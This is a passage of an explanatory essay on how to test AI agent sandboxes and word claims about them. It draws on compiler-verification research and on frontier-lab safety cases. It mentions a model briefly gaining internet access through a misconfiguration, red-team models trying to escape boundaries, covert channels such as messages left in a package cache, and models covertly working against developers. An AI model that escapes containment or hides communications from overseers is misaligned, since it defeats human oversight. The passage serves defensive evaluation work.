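In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a processor. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs and compares the results from several compilers, since a disagreement means at least one is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that its translation preserves a program's behaviour. The wrong-code bugs Csmith found in CompCert were in its unproved parts. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. The description set no limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so CompCert produced instructions with numbers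 too large to fit.

In every other compiler tested, Csmith also found bugs in the middle end, the part that optimises programs. It found none in CompCert's middle end, which the proof covers. Csmith then ran on a later development version of CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors. That clean run deserves more weight than most because the other compilers served as positive controls, and Csmith had found wrong-code errors in all of them.

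Both studies suggest testing hardest where the proof relies on unproved code or on a description of something outside the proof. However, neither study involves sandboxes, and 16 bugs in three research systems don't show how many an owner will find. For the mirror company, the places to test hardest are the filter's parsing of requests, the program that loads the rules, the tools that might bypass the filter, and the mirror itself. The company needs fewer attempts on combinations of host, port and method because the solver has already covered them.

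### Wording the claim

"The sandbox was red-teamed and is secure" is a poor claim. It names no property, version or attacker, and "secure" covers actions that nobody modelled or tried. The mirror company could support something like this:

> The solver found no request that rule file 14 permits but version 3 of our statement of intent forbids, where a request is described by its host, port, method and address. We assume that the filter reads requests as the formulas describe them, that the agent has no other way out of the sandbox, and that the mirror forwards nothing. On sandbox version 2.6 with that rule file, all seven scripted actions gave the required result with each of the agent's tools. Two testers who had both policies made 500 attempts in five days, using model M and 50 million tokens. A scorer working from the statement of intent recorded no violation. In a test copy, the same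 team found six of ten planted weaknesses, but none of the three in the network rules. Neither the check nor the test covers data that the agent conveys through its choice of package.

A reader can dispute each part of this claim separately. Someone who knows that the mirror forwards requests can point to the false assumption, and someone with a stronger model than M knows to repeat the attack with it. The sentence about planted weaknesses is unflattering, but without it a reader would give too much weight to the clean run on network access. The company can improve the result reported in that sentence by finding a better team.

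The proof in the first paragraph does not strengthen the evidence in the second. Singh and colleagues propose a "weakest-link" rule, under which a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest kind of evidence it needs. In their robotics example, a complete record of contact forces cannot support a claim about safe contact if the calibration file is missing. A sandbox report has the same problem if nobody recorded which rule file was loaded during the test.

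When two gaps are independent, halving the chance of the likelier one does more to reduce the chance of having any gap. Suppose the owner puts the chance of a remaining policy gap at 5% and that of an enforcement gap at 29%, and treats the two as independent. The chance of at least one gap is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.71, or about 33%. A better specification check that halves the chance of a policy gap lowers the total to 31%, while better testing that halves the chance of an enforcement gap lowers it to 19%.

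### What voids a result

The claim above applies to one rule file, one version of the sandbox and one attacker. Different changes affect the check and the test differently.

| Change | Effect on the check | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| A new rule | Void. Rerun it on the complete policy | Repeat the scripted actions and any attack the rule could affect |
| A new allowed service | Void. Add the service, and whatever it can reach, to the model first | The old test is no evidence about the service. Attack it too |
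| A software update | Stands if the rules keep their meaning and the assumptions still hold | Void for anything the update could affect |
| A more capable model | Stands for actions within the model | Scripted results stand, but the red team's clean run is weaker evidence |
| A changed statement of intent | Void | Rescore the saved records and test any new prohibition |

A software update outside the sandbox can invalidate the check's result. If the mirror's administrator installs a version that fetches missing packages from the internet, the assumption that the mirror forwards nothing becomes false, even though the formulas haven't changed. Someone therefore has to review the list of assumptions after each update. Changes to rules are easier to handle automatically. Google suggests running its verifier in the pipeline that tests and installs changes, so that it checks any policy an AI agent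 has rewritten before that policy takes effect.

The scripted commands do the same thing when the model becomes more capable, because they never depended on its skill. The red team's search did depend on it, so a company that replaces its agent with a stronger one should have an attacker at least as strong as the new agent test the sandbox. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed a broader version of this for the industry, requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. The proposal does not specify who would enforce this.

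A test result can also turn out to have been invalid from the start because the environment was misconfigured. SC Media advises buyers of AI evaluations to ask whether the evaluator could tell them, months later, if their runs had used a configuration since found to be faulty. To do that, the evaluator needs a record of the version, the configuration, who approved it and any changes since. Without that record, finding one misconfigured environment casts doubt on every test the evaluator ran at the time.

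New attackers can invalidate a claim about a sandbox even when the sandbox hasn't changed. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 with new safeguards, after one had briefly gained internet access through a misconfiguration. Singh also reports, in the Reuters article *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that about three weeks later METR and Redwood Research announced they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

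### What developers are now asked to show

Companies that train the most advanced models have begun to collect such claims in safety cases, an idea that comes from industries where failures can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results of its actions.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*,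 the guidelines do not cover deployment. The containment measures include repeated attacks on the sandbox by partly trained frontier models, and attacks on every service that a model could reach during training. OpenAI would also store transcripts where nobody can alter them.

A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI would review the documentation. A member of another team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to verify the contents, and a plan to pause all affected runs is triggered if a new problem, such as a vulnerability, could invalidate the case. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list good but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently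 advanced system, and worries about its reliance on enumerating risks, which is also a weakness of a specification check.

Singh and colleagues define a sandbox to include a bundle of evidence and a list of residual risks. The evidence includes the scenarios, software versions, traces, attacks and interventions, and the residual risks include conditions that nobody represented or tested. The mirror company's note about the choice of package belongs on that list. Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to test continuously whether a developer's internal agents can bypass their restrictions, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change.

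These requirements do not include comparing the written policy with the intended one. Attacks on a sandbox and questions about bypassing restrictions mainly test enforcement. An evaluator examining the restrictions could ask whether they are the right ones, and someone could raise the same question in a dissent report, but a developer could meet the requirements without anyone doing so.

OpenAI has since moved a little closer. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes having teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or communicate with agents OpenAI means to isolate them from. OpenAI's intent defines the last goal, so a scorer who used it would count messages left in a package cache as a violation even if the configuration allowed them. But the attackers still have to find such a channel, and comparing the intended policy with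 the configured one could reveal it without an attack if the model of the sandbox included the cache.

Outside evaluators are also starting work at OpenAI. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four organisations in November to complement its safety cases, though with less access than its chief executive had promised. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models work covertly against their developers, including the claim that strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit such behaviour. Like the mirror company's claim, that one needs to specify the attacker and the budget. Apollo plans to publish its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.
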